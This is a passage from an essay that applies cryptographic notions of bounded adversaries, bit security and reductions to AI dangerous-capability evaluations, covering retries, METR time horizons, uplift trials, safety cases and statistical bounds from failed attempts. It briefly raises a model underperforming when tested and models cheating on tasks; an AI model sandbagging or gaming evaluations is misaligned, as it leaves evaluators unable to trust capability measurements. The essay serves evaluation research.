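If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3, the attacker eventually succeeds 81% of the time when the defender notices a tenth of failures, and 46% of the time when the defender notices half. If the defender notices every failure, the attacker gets only one attempt and succeeds 30% of the time. On AISI's simulated network, nothing happened when a model set off an alarm, so d, the chance that a failure is noticed, was effectively zero and a patient attacker could keep going. An evaluator can't tell from the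 success rate alone how dangerous the same model would be on a defended network.

### Combining cost and probability

Cryptographers' equivalent of Irregular's cost per success is the ratio T/ε, where T is an attack's running time and ε is its probability of success. An exhaustive search for a 128-bit key has a ratio of 2¹²⁸ trials, whether the adversary makes one trial or a billion. A scheme has "128 bits of security" in this sense if no adversary can get the ratio below 2¹²⁸.

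An AI model's ratio of tokens to success probability changes with the length of an attempt. In the earlier example of a success curve (20% after 1 million tokens, 40% after 3 million and 60% after 8 million), the ratios are 5 million, 7.5 million and about 13 million tokens per success. If attempts were independent, stopping after 1 million tokens and starting again would therefore use the fewest tokens per success. On AISI's network attack, which has a threshold of 30 million tokens, short attempts would never succeed. An evaluator who reports tokens per success should look for the attempt length at which that number is lowest.

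The ratio T/ε also applies only if the adversary can tell when it has won. In a distinguishing game, such as the one for pseudorandom generators, nobody tells the adversary whether its answer is right. It can repeat its test on fresh strings and see which answer comes up more often, but with an advantage of ε it needs about 1/ε² repetitions before the difference can be told apart from chance. That is about 10,000 repetitions instead of 100 for an advantage of 1%, and about 2⁸⁰ instead of 2⁴⁰ for an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁰. Cryptographers therefore often use T/ε² for these games and T/ε for games in which the adversary must find something, such as a key.

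Micciancio and Walter (2018), in *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives*, proposed one definition for both kinds of game. They wanted "k bits of security" to mean that a scheme is as hard to break as an ideal one that forces the attacker to search through all k-bit keys. Their adversary may also decline to answer, which makes a large difference. Imagine two adversaries in a yes-or-no game:

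- Alice always answers, and is right 50.5% of the time.
- Bob says "don't know" 99% of the time, and is always right when he does answer.

If Bob guessed instead of declining, he would also be right 50.5% of the time, so both have an advantage of 1%. But Alice needs about 10,000 repetitions to be fairly sure of the answer, whereas Bob needs about 100 before he gives an answer. For the same reason, a model that can identify its correct answers, or that comes with a program to check them, can be far more useful than its average score suggests.

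The cryptographers Watanabe and Yasunaga include the repetition in their definition of bit security. An inner adversary plays the game once, using an amount of computation T. An outer adversary runs the inner one N times and combines the results, with N large enough that the outer adversary wins almost every time. The bit security is the logarithm of the smallest total computation, N × T, that any such pair needs. N is roughly 1/ε when the game is to find a key, because every run has a new key and one success is enough. Distinguishing two things takes roughly 1/ε² runs, because every run has the same hidden bit and the outer adversary has to guess it from all the answers.

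Watanabe and Yasunaga's approach suits AI best when an elicitor can retry safely. An evaluator could report the total resources needed to reach a chosen chance of success, such as 95%, including those spent checking the attempts. Unlike T/ε, this figure doesn't hide tasks that the model can never do. If a model always succeeds on 30% of targets and never on the rest, the ratio suggests that a success takes about three attempts, but no number of attempts gives the spy a 95% chance against a particular network. The evaluator would have to change the definition in one way, to let the elicitor retry the same target, because the cryptographic adversary gets a new key each time.

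Neither approach works when failures are costly. There, an evaluator should report the success rate of a first attempt and what that attempt cost.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI capability that has a success probability in its definition. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR calculates it as follows:

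1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in its 2026 collection, it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's figure.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with a limit on tokens and time. METR checks that the token limit was high enough and that the model didn't cheat.
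3. METR fits a curve of the form log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, where t is the human time and p the model's chance of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon for any success rate q as the human time at which the model's average success rate over a given collection of tasks is q. The horizon therefore depends on the collection, and METR's consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score.

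Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the best public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. They estimate that horizons now double every 3.6 months.

METR needed harder tasks because its older collection couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the older data and found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times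 changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so METR's data are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of exactly what a given model can do.

Equal multiples of human time don't represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

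A model's time horizon is much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. GPT-5's is 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures from METR's report on the model, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. But the two horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, with doubling times of 212 and 213 days in METR's original data. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it will reach any given length two doublings after the 50% horizon does. Two doublings took 14 months at the 2025 pace, and would take about 7 months at the pace that Kinniment and colleagues report.

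High success rates are also harder to measure. METR says that estimating a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. AISI has had trouble even at 80%. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks in AISI's cyber collection, so there were no failures to show where the model's reliability starts to drop.

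### Does each extra minute carry the same risk?

Ord proposed a simple rule for getting from one success rate to another. Suppose that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then falls exponentially, like the amount of a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon h is its half-life:

Pr[success on a task of length t] = 2^(−t/h).

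This is what one would expect if tasks consist of many steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole attempt. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The rule gives these horizons for a model with a half-life of 27 hours:

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 23 minutes |
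| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 2.3 minutes |

Ord fitted the rule to METR's early data and judged that it did roughly as well overall as METR's own curve, though he ran no formal comparison. The rule predicts 44 minutes for GPT-5, a third of its 50% horizon, but the measured figure was 25 minutes. In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, so he concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

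Zhao showed that METR's curve can't establish this, for a reason Ord had already raised in a footnote. Suppose that a model has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is 1 hour for half of the tasks and 10 hours for the other half. Its average success rate falls to 50% at 2.6 hours but doesn't reach 25% until 10 hours. Failures appear to become rarer as tasks go on, even though the rate on each task is constant, because the model fails nearly all the long tasks of the harder kind and only the easier kind affects the rest of the curve.

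Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, a model is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. This holds for any half-life, and so for any mixture of half-lives, provided that short and long tasks have the same mixture and the runs don't influence each other. The task length at which the model succeeds in both runs half the time should then be exactly half its ordinary horizon.

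In METR's data it is usually longer than that. Zhao's median estimates for the strongest models imply that requiring two successes divides the horizon by about 1.4 in the newer data and 1.3 in the older, instead of 2. This points in the opposite direction from Ord's second conclusion. Either the risk of failure rises during a task, perhaps because errors accumulate, or long tasks are harder for AI than you would expect from the human times. Zhao says it isn't possible to tell which from the data. The finding also depends on which tasks are included. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten strongest models in the newer data differed clearly from a constant failure rate.

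Ord's rule is still useful for rough estimates, but it can't establish a claim about 99% success from one about 50%. For GPT-5, the rule gives a 99% horizon of 2 minutes, while extending METR's curve through the measured 50% and 80% points gives about 30 seconds. Anyone who needs 99% reliability should ask for tests at that level.

### Uplift as advantage

A success rate includes what people could have done anyway. Uplift removes this:

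uplift = Pr[success with the model] − Pr[success without it].

A model's advantage has the same form as a distinguisher's advantage, but the success rate of people without the model replaces the distinguisher's probability in the second game. Those people should still have everything else that people can use. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend giving the comparison group web search and other ordinary tools, since withholding them would make the model look more helpful than it is.

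The RAND trial described at the start measured uplift in this sense. Its estimates of 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants are imprecise. If about 78 people have AI and 78 don't, and half of them succeed, a difference must reach about 16 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, and the threshold is higher for novices alone. A trial of this size could easily miss an uplift of 10 points, which would matter a great deal if thousands of people made the same attempt.

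Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should worry more about missing a real effect than about raising a false alarm, and should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest concerning uplift. They also recommend testing the AI alone, as a third condition. The later RAND test shows why, although it used newer models. Its agent solved every challenge with practically no human help, so a novice who just started the agent could have done far better than the trial's participants. Uplift measured with people depends on how well they use the model, so it may be a poor guide to what they could get from it with more practice or a better tool.

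Vaccaro and colleagues use the ratio of the two success rates as their main measure, rather than the difference. The choice can change which model looks more dangerous. If a model raises success from 0.1% to 1%, the ratio is 10, and nine more of every thousand people who try will succeed. If another raises it from 40% to 80%, the ratio is only 2, but 400 more of every thousand will succeed. The ratio becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without the model, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. But it is infinite whether the model raises success to 1% or to 100%, and a small comparison group may have no successes by chance. The difference is better for estimating harm because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. Publishing both success rates lets readers calculate either measure.

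The baseline rises as other tools improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a randomised pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster. One group used Claude Fable 5, and the comparison group used Claude Opus 4.6, an older but still capable model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is the gain over Opus 4.6, and the gain over having no AI could be much larger.

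A developer could report a small uplift because a competitor's model is already nearly as good. Suppose nobody can do a task without AI, and ten successive models each raise the success rate by 4 percentage points over the previous one. Every developer could truthfully say that its release added only 4 points, yet people with the tenth model would succeed 40% of the time. Cryptographers add up advantages in the same way in a hybrid argument, where they change one game into another through a series of small steps. They can ignore the total only if it is negligible. An uplift claim should therefore give the date and name the tools the comparison group had, and evaluators should keep one baseline fixed from model to model so that readers can work out the total uplift.

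## Claims that some method works and claims that none does

One working method is enough to establish a bounded capability claim. A bounded inability claim also covers methods nobody has thought of, so failed methods can't prove it, no matter how many have been tried.

A few successes are enough to put a useful lower bound on a model's success rate. One success in a single attempt shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at least 5%, because a model with a lower rate would have succeeded less than one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, AISI's first result on its 32-step network attack, 3 successes in 10 attempts, puts the rate at about 9% or more. Those ten attempts would have been good grounds for withdrawing a claim that no method with 100 million tokens per attempt succeeds more than 5% of the time.

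A success is easy to check if other people have the resources to repeat it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES. As *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out, the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up and much harder to check. A machine-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem is the right one. A capability claim therefore needs an argument, as an inability claim does, when the method requires more resources than anyone has.

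### A program that exists but that nobody can write

The claim that no method works is hard to define precisely. A hash function turns a string of any length into one of fixed length, which is 512 bits for SHA-512. People use the result as a fingerprint of a file, so nobody should be able to find a collision, meaning two different strings with the same result. The obvious definition is that no efficient algorithm outputs a collision.

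No hash function meets this definition. There are 2ⁿ possible hashes of n bits but 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most n bits, so at least two of those strings have the same hash. A program that prints those two strings is short, runs almost instantly and always succeeds. *A footnote on collision-resistance* gives such a program for SHA-512, with nonsense in place of the two strings, because nobody knows what they are.

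Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, explains that people who call a hash function collision-resistant mean that nobody *knows* an efficient algorithm for finding collisions. A mathematical definition can't easily refer to what people know, so cryptographers usually define a family of hash functions, each with its own public key, and require the adversary to find a collision for a randomly chosen key. This helps because a short program can't store a collision for every key. But Rogaway objects that real hash functions have no such key. NIST published SHA-1 as a single function and never said it had picked SHA-1 at random from a family.

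His own solution is to leave "collision-resistant" undefined and change the theorems that use it. Take a signature scheme that can only sign strings of n bits. To sign a longer message, the user hashes it and signs the hash. A traditional theorem would say that if an efficient attack on this combined scheme exists, then so does an efficient attack on either the original scheme or the hash function. That is true but empty, since an efficient attack on the hash function always exists. Rogaway instead writes down how to convert one attack into the other:

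1. Run the attacker on the combined scheme, and record every message that it asks the signer to sign.
2. When the attacker forges a signature on a new message, compare the hash of that message with the hashes of the recorded ones.
3. If the hash matches one of them, the two messages are a collision.
4. If it matches none of them, the attacker has forged a signature on a string that the original scheme never signed, and so has broken the original scheme.

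The attacker's advantage is therefore at most the sum of the advantages of two new attackers, one against the hash function and one against the original scheme. Both take only slightly longer to run than the first. Anyone who knows how to break the combined scheme also knows how to break one of its parts, even if other attacks exist that nobody can write down. Rogaway adds that such a guarantee is useful for as long as people don't know how to break the parts. If nobody can factor huge numbers for another hundred years, a signature scheme whose security rests on factoring in this way will resist forgery for that long.

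### Prompts that contain the answer

The same problem arises for AI. Suppose the task is to factor a particular 2,048-bit number, the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Some prompt contains the two primes and tells the model to repeat them, and even a weak model would succeed with it. The claim "No prompt makes this model factor the number" is therefore false, even if nobody can write that prompt. The same is true of any task whose fixed answer fits in a prompt, including a capture-the-flag puzzle.

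One fix is to name the method. This works well for capability claims, because anyone who reads the prompt can see whether it contains the answer. It helps much less with inability claims. An evaluator can list the methods that failed, but a government that fears an attack wants to know whether a method the evaluator didn't try would work. Rogaway avoids this difficulty by making his theorems conditional. The equivalent for AI would be a claim that anyone who can get the model to do X can also do Y, which is reassuring only if there is good reason to think that nobody can do Y.

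The other repair is to count the work of finding the method, as Bernstein and Lange do for attacks that need a great deal of preparation. An elicitor has to find the primes before putting them in a prompt, so if the budget includes that work, producing the prompt takes as much computation as factoring the number in some other way. But this doesn't quite solve the problem for a fixed task, because there is also a program that prints the finished prompt without any search, and it takes almost no computation to run. Bernstein and Lange's limit on program length doesn't exclude it, since one of the primes takes up only 128 bytes, far less than any useful scaffold. The limit is more effective when the answer is long.

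Keyed hash functions suggest a better solution: pick the task at random after the elicitor has finished preparing. The elicitor then cannot supply the answer in advance, because no short prompt contains the factors of every 2,048-bit number. Fluri and colleagues did something similar when they reran each winning attack program with fresh random values. The builder of a simulated network can likewise change the passwords before every attempt.

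For one-of-a-kind tasks, such as breaking into a particular company, evaluators have to use the informal meaning of inability, which is that nobody knows a method or could find one within the budget. An inability claim of this kind depends partly on what people know and can find, so it can become false without any change in the model.

### What a reduction guarantees

Cryptographers can't try every attack either. They rely on reductions to problems they assume are hard, and Rogaway's conversion is one example.

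Reductions usually lose something. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, describe how to measure the loss. Suppose an adversary breaks the scheme in time T with probability ε, and the reduction turns it into a method that solves the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The tightness gap is

T′ε/(Tε′),

which is the cost per success of solving the problem divided by the cost per success of breaking the scheme. If the gap is 1 and the problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, breaking the scheme takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps too. If the gap is 2⁴⁰, the proof guarantees only 2⁸⁸.

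Some gaps are so large that the proof guarantees nothing in practice. Koblitz and Menezes cite an analysis of a central theorem about lattices, the mathematical objects behind many quantum-resistant schemes, which found a gap of 2⁵⁰⁴ for reasonable key sizes. The designers of MQDSS, another signature scheme, had an asymptotic proof and chose key sizes for 128 bits of security based on the fastest known attacks on the underlying problem. In 2019 two researchers showed how to forge a signature in 2⁹⁵ operations, about nine billion times fewer than the intended 2¹²⁸. This didn't contradict the proof, because the proof didn't cover any particular key size.

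A guarantee can also weaken because the reduction relies on something that exists but that nobody can find. HMAC, which is built from a hash function, is a widely used method for detecting changes to a message. In 2006 Bellare published a proof that turns an attacker on NMAC, a close relative of HMAC, into an attacker on a component of the hash function. The second attacker needs a certain pair of messages that nobody knows how to compute. Anyone using the proof must therefore assume that the component resists even attackers who are given such a pair, and they can do much better than attackers who just guess keys. Bellare had estimated that NMAC with the hash function MD5 was secure up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) queries. When Koblitz and Menezes repeated the calculation for attackers with this kind of help, they got at most 2²² (about four million).

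A reduction also gives no more assurance than the assumption it rests on, and Koblitz and Menezes list many assumptions that failed. One encryption scheme relied on a new problem about systems of quadratic equations, and its designers claimed at least 80 bits of security. Other researchers recovered the private keys in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and 30 minutes for another. A problem that Schnorr described in 2001 had no known efficient solution until 2021, when a group found one that breaks his signature scheme in realistic conditions. Koblitz and Menezes remark that people have little incentive to look for fast solutions to unnatural problems. If hardly anyone has tried to solve a problem, the lack of a known solution is weak evidence that it is hard.

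### The dispute over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes had started this criticism years earlier. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to security, and that it leads to confusing papers. The *Journal of Cryptology* published the article under a new category, "position papers". According to *Editor's Note* (2007), some cryptographers thought it didn't belong in the journal. Goldreich, in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), called their claims "utterly wrong" and accused them of misunderstanding 25 years of theoretical research. A milder reply was that they had collected some bad definitions, doubtful assumptions and faulty proofs, which are to be expected in a young field, and had wrongly generalised from these to all security proofs.

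The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs make authors be more precise and rule out categories of attack, so that others can concentrate on the rest. They mostly object to the word "proof", which suggests certainty to outsiders, and would prefer "argument". Their opponents don't deny that most of these proofs depend on assumptions.

Two of Koblitz and Menezes's examples are relevant to AI evaluations. OCB2, a scheme for authenticated encryption, came with a security proof in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009, but the proof was wrong, and researchers found practical attacks in 2018. The second example is a 2009 proof for the way two Bluetooth devices agree on a key. The proof assumed that the devices check both coordinates of certain points on a curve, but real devices checked only one, and nine years later two researchers used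 the difference to attack every implementation. The proof covered a slightly different protocol from the one in use, and evaluators run a similar risk whenever they test a model on a stand-in for the real task.

### Weaknesses that had always been there

Evidence from failed attacks can also be misleading. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, and the new quantum-resistant standards are unaffected. Three days earlier, three US government cybersecurity bodies (ONCD, NSA and CISA) had confirmed that the discoveries affect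 some cryptography in current use. NIST (2026) also called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections, given how capable AI tools have become.

Before these discoveries, such weaknesses existed but nobody knew of them. Years of failed attacks were direct evidence only that no weakness was known, but people also treated them as evidence that none existed. The people who failed had mostly worked without AI, so their failures were a poor guide to what an attacker with a much stronger search tool would find.

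Outsiders can't tell how much security has been lost. A weakness that reduces an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹²⁰ leaves users safe, but one that reduces it to 2⁶⁰ doesn't. Both companies now plan to move to the new standards several years earlier, in the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the matter seriously.

Goldwasser (2026), who helped invent security definitions, sees no crisis. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* argues that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and adapt to new discoveries, not from the absence of attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in people trusting encryption. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a similar argument from the cryptographer Matthew Green. If AI doesn't break all the hard problems that cryptographers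 use, Green expects people will have much better reason to trust the ones that survive.

Green's argument is sound, because a failed attack is stronger evidence when the attacker is more capable. It applies equally to claims that an AI model can't do something. The evidence for those claims today is mostly that human evaluators, with some automated help, failed to get the model to do it. AI agents can also search for prompts and write scaffolds, and when they get better at it, those earlier failures will be weaker evidence.

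### Evaluators who are stronger than the attackers

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can give lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether an elicitor has drawn out the model's full capability. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

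Somebody worried only about misuse, however, needs an upper bound only on what real attackers could achieve, rather than on what any possible method could. The evaluators can therefore act as a "bounding adversary", a term some AI safety researchers use for a team at least as capable as the attackers it stands in for. If such a team fails, the attackers will probably fail too.

This comparison is fairly easy for weak attackers. A hundred full-time specialists have more labour and skill than a lone criminal, and the developer can give them a helpful-only version of the model and let them fine-tune it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this second advantage depends on keeping the weights secure, since an attacker who steals them has much the same access as the evaluators. They also doubt that evaluators can match a hostile state, whose abilities are secret and therefore hard even to estimate.

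The number of attackers matters as well as their skill. Suppose an evaluation team has a 1% chance of finding a method that makes the model do something dangerous, and each lone attacker has a 0.1% chance. The team is ten times as likely to succeed as any one attacker, but if a thousand attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A bounding adversary has to be at least as good as all the attackers combined, so comparing it with a typical attacker can be badly misleading. In practice, attackers tend to try the same ideas, which lowers the true figure, but they also publish what works, which makes one success much more harmful.

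The comparison also goes out of date as people publish better scaffolds and fine-tuning methods. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and withdraw the model if necessary. A developer that releases the weights can't withdraw them, so its evaluators would have to get as much out of the model before release as researchers ever will with later methods, which no team can do.

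Even an excellent team could also underestimate a model that itself underperforms when somebody tests it.

### Easier tasks that the dangerous task requires

Evaluators usually can't test the dangerous task itself. Attacking a real power station, for example, would be illegal and harmful. They can instead test an easier task that the dangerous one requires. If a model can't find flaws in small programs, it probably can't find them in the software that runs a power station.

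Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked this idea into a full argument about cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear power, aviation and several other industries already use them. Their template goes roughly as follows:

1. Identify the easiest ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm. Each combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. The main example is a technical person with no security expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
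2. Choose proxy tasks that can stand in for the attack. Here they are two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. Set a threshold by estimating how people at different levels of skill would score without the model.
3. Test the model, putting in as much elicitation effort as the attacker would. For an unsophisticated attacker, limited effort may be enough. For a sophisticated one, the evaluators should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little benefit.
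4. If the model doesn't lift the non-expert to the level of the next attacker up, a "cybersecurity apprentice", conclude that this route to harm is closed. If all the easiest routes are closed, the harder ones are unlikely to be a serious concern.

Goemans and colleagues' argument looks a lot like a reduction. They argue that anyone who could use the model for a real attack could also use it to solve the puzzles, so failure at the puzzles implies failure at the attack.

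But a cryptographer proves the link between the two tasks, while Goemans and colleagues support it with expert opinion and experiments. The link can also fail in ways that no puzzle would reveal. For example, an attacker who tricks an employee into giving away a password doesn't need to find a software flaw. Goemans and colleagues try to cover known kinds of attack by listing them. For new kinds, they rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.

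They acknowledge such weaknesses, which they call "defeaters". For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose puzzles that the model is bad at, or a state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws that the evaluators have never seen. They also treat every step of the argument as either true or false, and suggest that later work should attach probabilities. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 90% likely to hold, the probability that all five hold is only 59%. This loss resembles a tightness gap, except that cryptographers can calculate a tightness gap, while the 90% would be a guess.

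The template only works if the model fails the easy tasks. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues could reasonably build an example around capture-the-flag puzzles. Claude Mythos Preview has since succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level ones, so its developer can hardly argue that it is unable to help a beginner with such puzzles. Success on the puzzles doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since the real task may be much harder, but the developer needs a different argument, such as that its safeguards prevent misuse. Developers can still make inability arguments for tasks that models fail, though models fail fewer and fewer easy tasks.

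### What zero successes can show

Statistics can make the evidence from failed attempts more precise. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each independent trial. It then fails all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with zero successes at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a success, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. If people try the same thing with the model a million times, they could succeed up to 10,000 times.

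| Trials, all failures | Highest rate not ruled out | Expected successes in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could also be zero. To be confident that it is no more than about one success in a million uses, an evaluator would need three million trials. At $10 each, roughly the average cost of AISI's longer cyber runs, the trials would cost $30 million.

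Repeated runs on the same tasks provide less evidence than the formula suggests. Suppose an evaluator runs 30 tasks ten times each and every run fails. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the nine extra runs per task add nothing, so the evaluator has 30 independent trials instead of 300, and the bound is about 10% of tasks instead of 1%. METR's repeated runs mostly either all succeeded or all failed on a given task, which suggests that real tests are often closer to this case.

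In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by estimating probabilities instead of counting successes. For each test prompt, they estimate how likely the model is to produce a given behaviour, even if it is very unlikely. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of prompts, so they can extrapolate to many more prompts than they tested. Their forecasts, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, held up over as much as three orders of magnitude, enough to go from a thousand test prompts to a million uses.

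Both approaches assume that later uses resemble the test. That may be roughly true of ordinary users as a group, but an attacker looks for whatever works. Suppose evaluators draw 300 prompts at random from a list of a million and none of them works. By the same formula, up to 10,000 prompts on the list could still work, and an attacker needs only one. The buffer overflow results show how large the difference between methods can be. More runs with the first scaffold would have measured the 5% more precisely but would not have revealed the 71% that another scaffold achieved. An inability claim is about the best method anyone could find, and trials bound only the success rate of the methods that the evaluators sampled.

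### The missing reductions

For one kind of task, inability claims about AI can rest on a reduction. Consider the claim that no elicitor using at most 2⁸⁰ operations, including the model's own, can get a certain model to find a random 128-bit AES key with a probability above 2⁻⁴⁰. An elicitor and a model together are an algorithm, so if they could do this, they would be an attack on AES within the same budget, and nearly all cryptographers assume that no such attack exists. The reduction is tight, but it applies to every model, however capable, so it provides no information specific to this one. It is also only as reliable as the assumption about AES, and the December announcement showed that AI models can help to overturn such assumptions.

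People can already do most dangerous tasks, so nobody can assume that these tasks are hard for every algorithm within a generous budget. AISI estimates, for example, that its 32-step attack would take a professional 20 hours. The assumption would have to be about the particular model instead, such as that nobody can get it to carry out the attack with a million dollars' worth of fine-tuning and prompting. There is no well-studied hard problem of that sort, and nobody has shown that a successful method for eliciting the attack could be converted into a method for solving such a problem with a known amount of resources.

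The pace of AI development makes it difficult for such a problem to emerge. AES is one fixed algorithm that specialists all over the world have attacked for decades, and every failed attack adds to the evidence for the same assumption. Outside evaluators may get less than a week with a new AI model before its release, and a stronger model often replaces it within months. Failure to elicit a capability from one model is weak evidence about its successor, so evaluators have to start almost from nothing with each new model.

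## Earlier uses of bounded adversaries in machine learning

Researchers have written definitions with a limited adversary for three problems in machine learning: fooling an image classifier, extracting personal data from published statistics, and making a general AI system misbehave. None of these problems is about what a model can do, but the first two definitions are old enough to show how people respond to fixed limits on the adversary.

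### Changes too small to see

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace the first problem to Szegedy and colleagues' discovery that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a good classifier mislabel it, even though the classifier labeled the original correctly.

The usual definition of resistance to such changes appears in Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Let fᵢ(x) be the score that a classifier gives label i for picture x, and let y be the right label. The classifier is robust at x within a limit r if

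f_y(x′) > fᵢ(x′)

for every wrong label i and every picture x′ whose colour values each differ from those of x by at most r. Pictures store colours as numbers from 0 to 255, and a common limit is r = 8/255, which lets the adversary move every number by up to 8 steps. The adversary may compute for as long as it likes and know everything about the classifier. The definition limits only what it may submit.

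Checking the definition exactly is very hard in general, so researchers use two approaches. They can attack the classifier, where any success disproves robustness at that picture, or they can try to prove that no permitted change to the picture would succeed.

Researchers who tested their own defences often used attacks that were too weak. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that others later showed to be less robust than reported. They also describe a warning sign called "hardness inversion", in which a defence appears more robust against a strictly stronger attacker. Since the stronger attacker can copy the weaker one, the evaluators must have run the stronger attack badly. This check works for capability claims too, as Qwen's lower score after fine-tuning showed.

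Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, tried to end the weak testing with a public leaderboard, which covers more than 120 models. Every classifier faces the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack, under the same limits. Some of these attacks use the classifier's internals. A large study had found that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures in the original papers. Because a defender could tune a classifier to survive AutoAttack, the leaderboard also accepts results from outsiders who design an attack for one defence. Capability evaluators could similarly adopt a public set of elicitation methods that everybody runs before reporting that a model has failed.

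A proof tracks ranges of possible values through the network. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second must output a value between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for each label's score. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no permitted change can alter the answer. The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists.

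Melis and colleagues first trained a network on attacked pictures, then trained a second one to imitate it while keeping these ranges narrow. They checked both networks with a slower, more exact method. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten categories, and TinyImageNet is a harder set.

| Pictures and limit | Network | Right on unchanged pictures | Survives AutoAttack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
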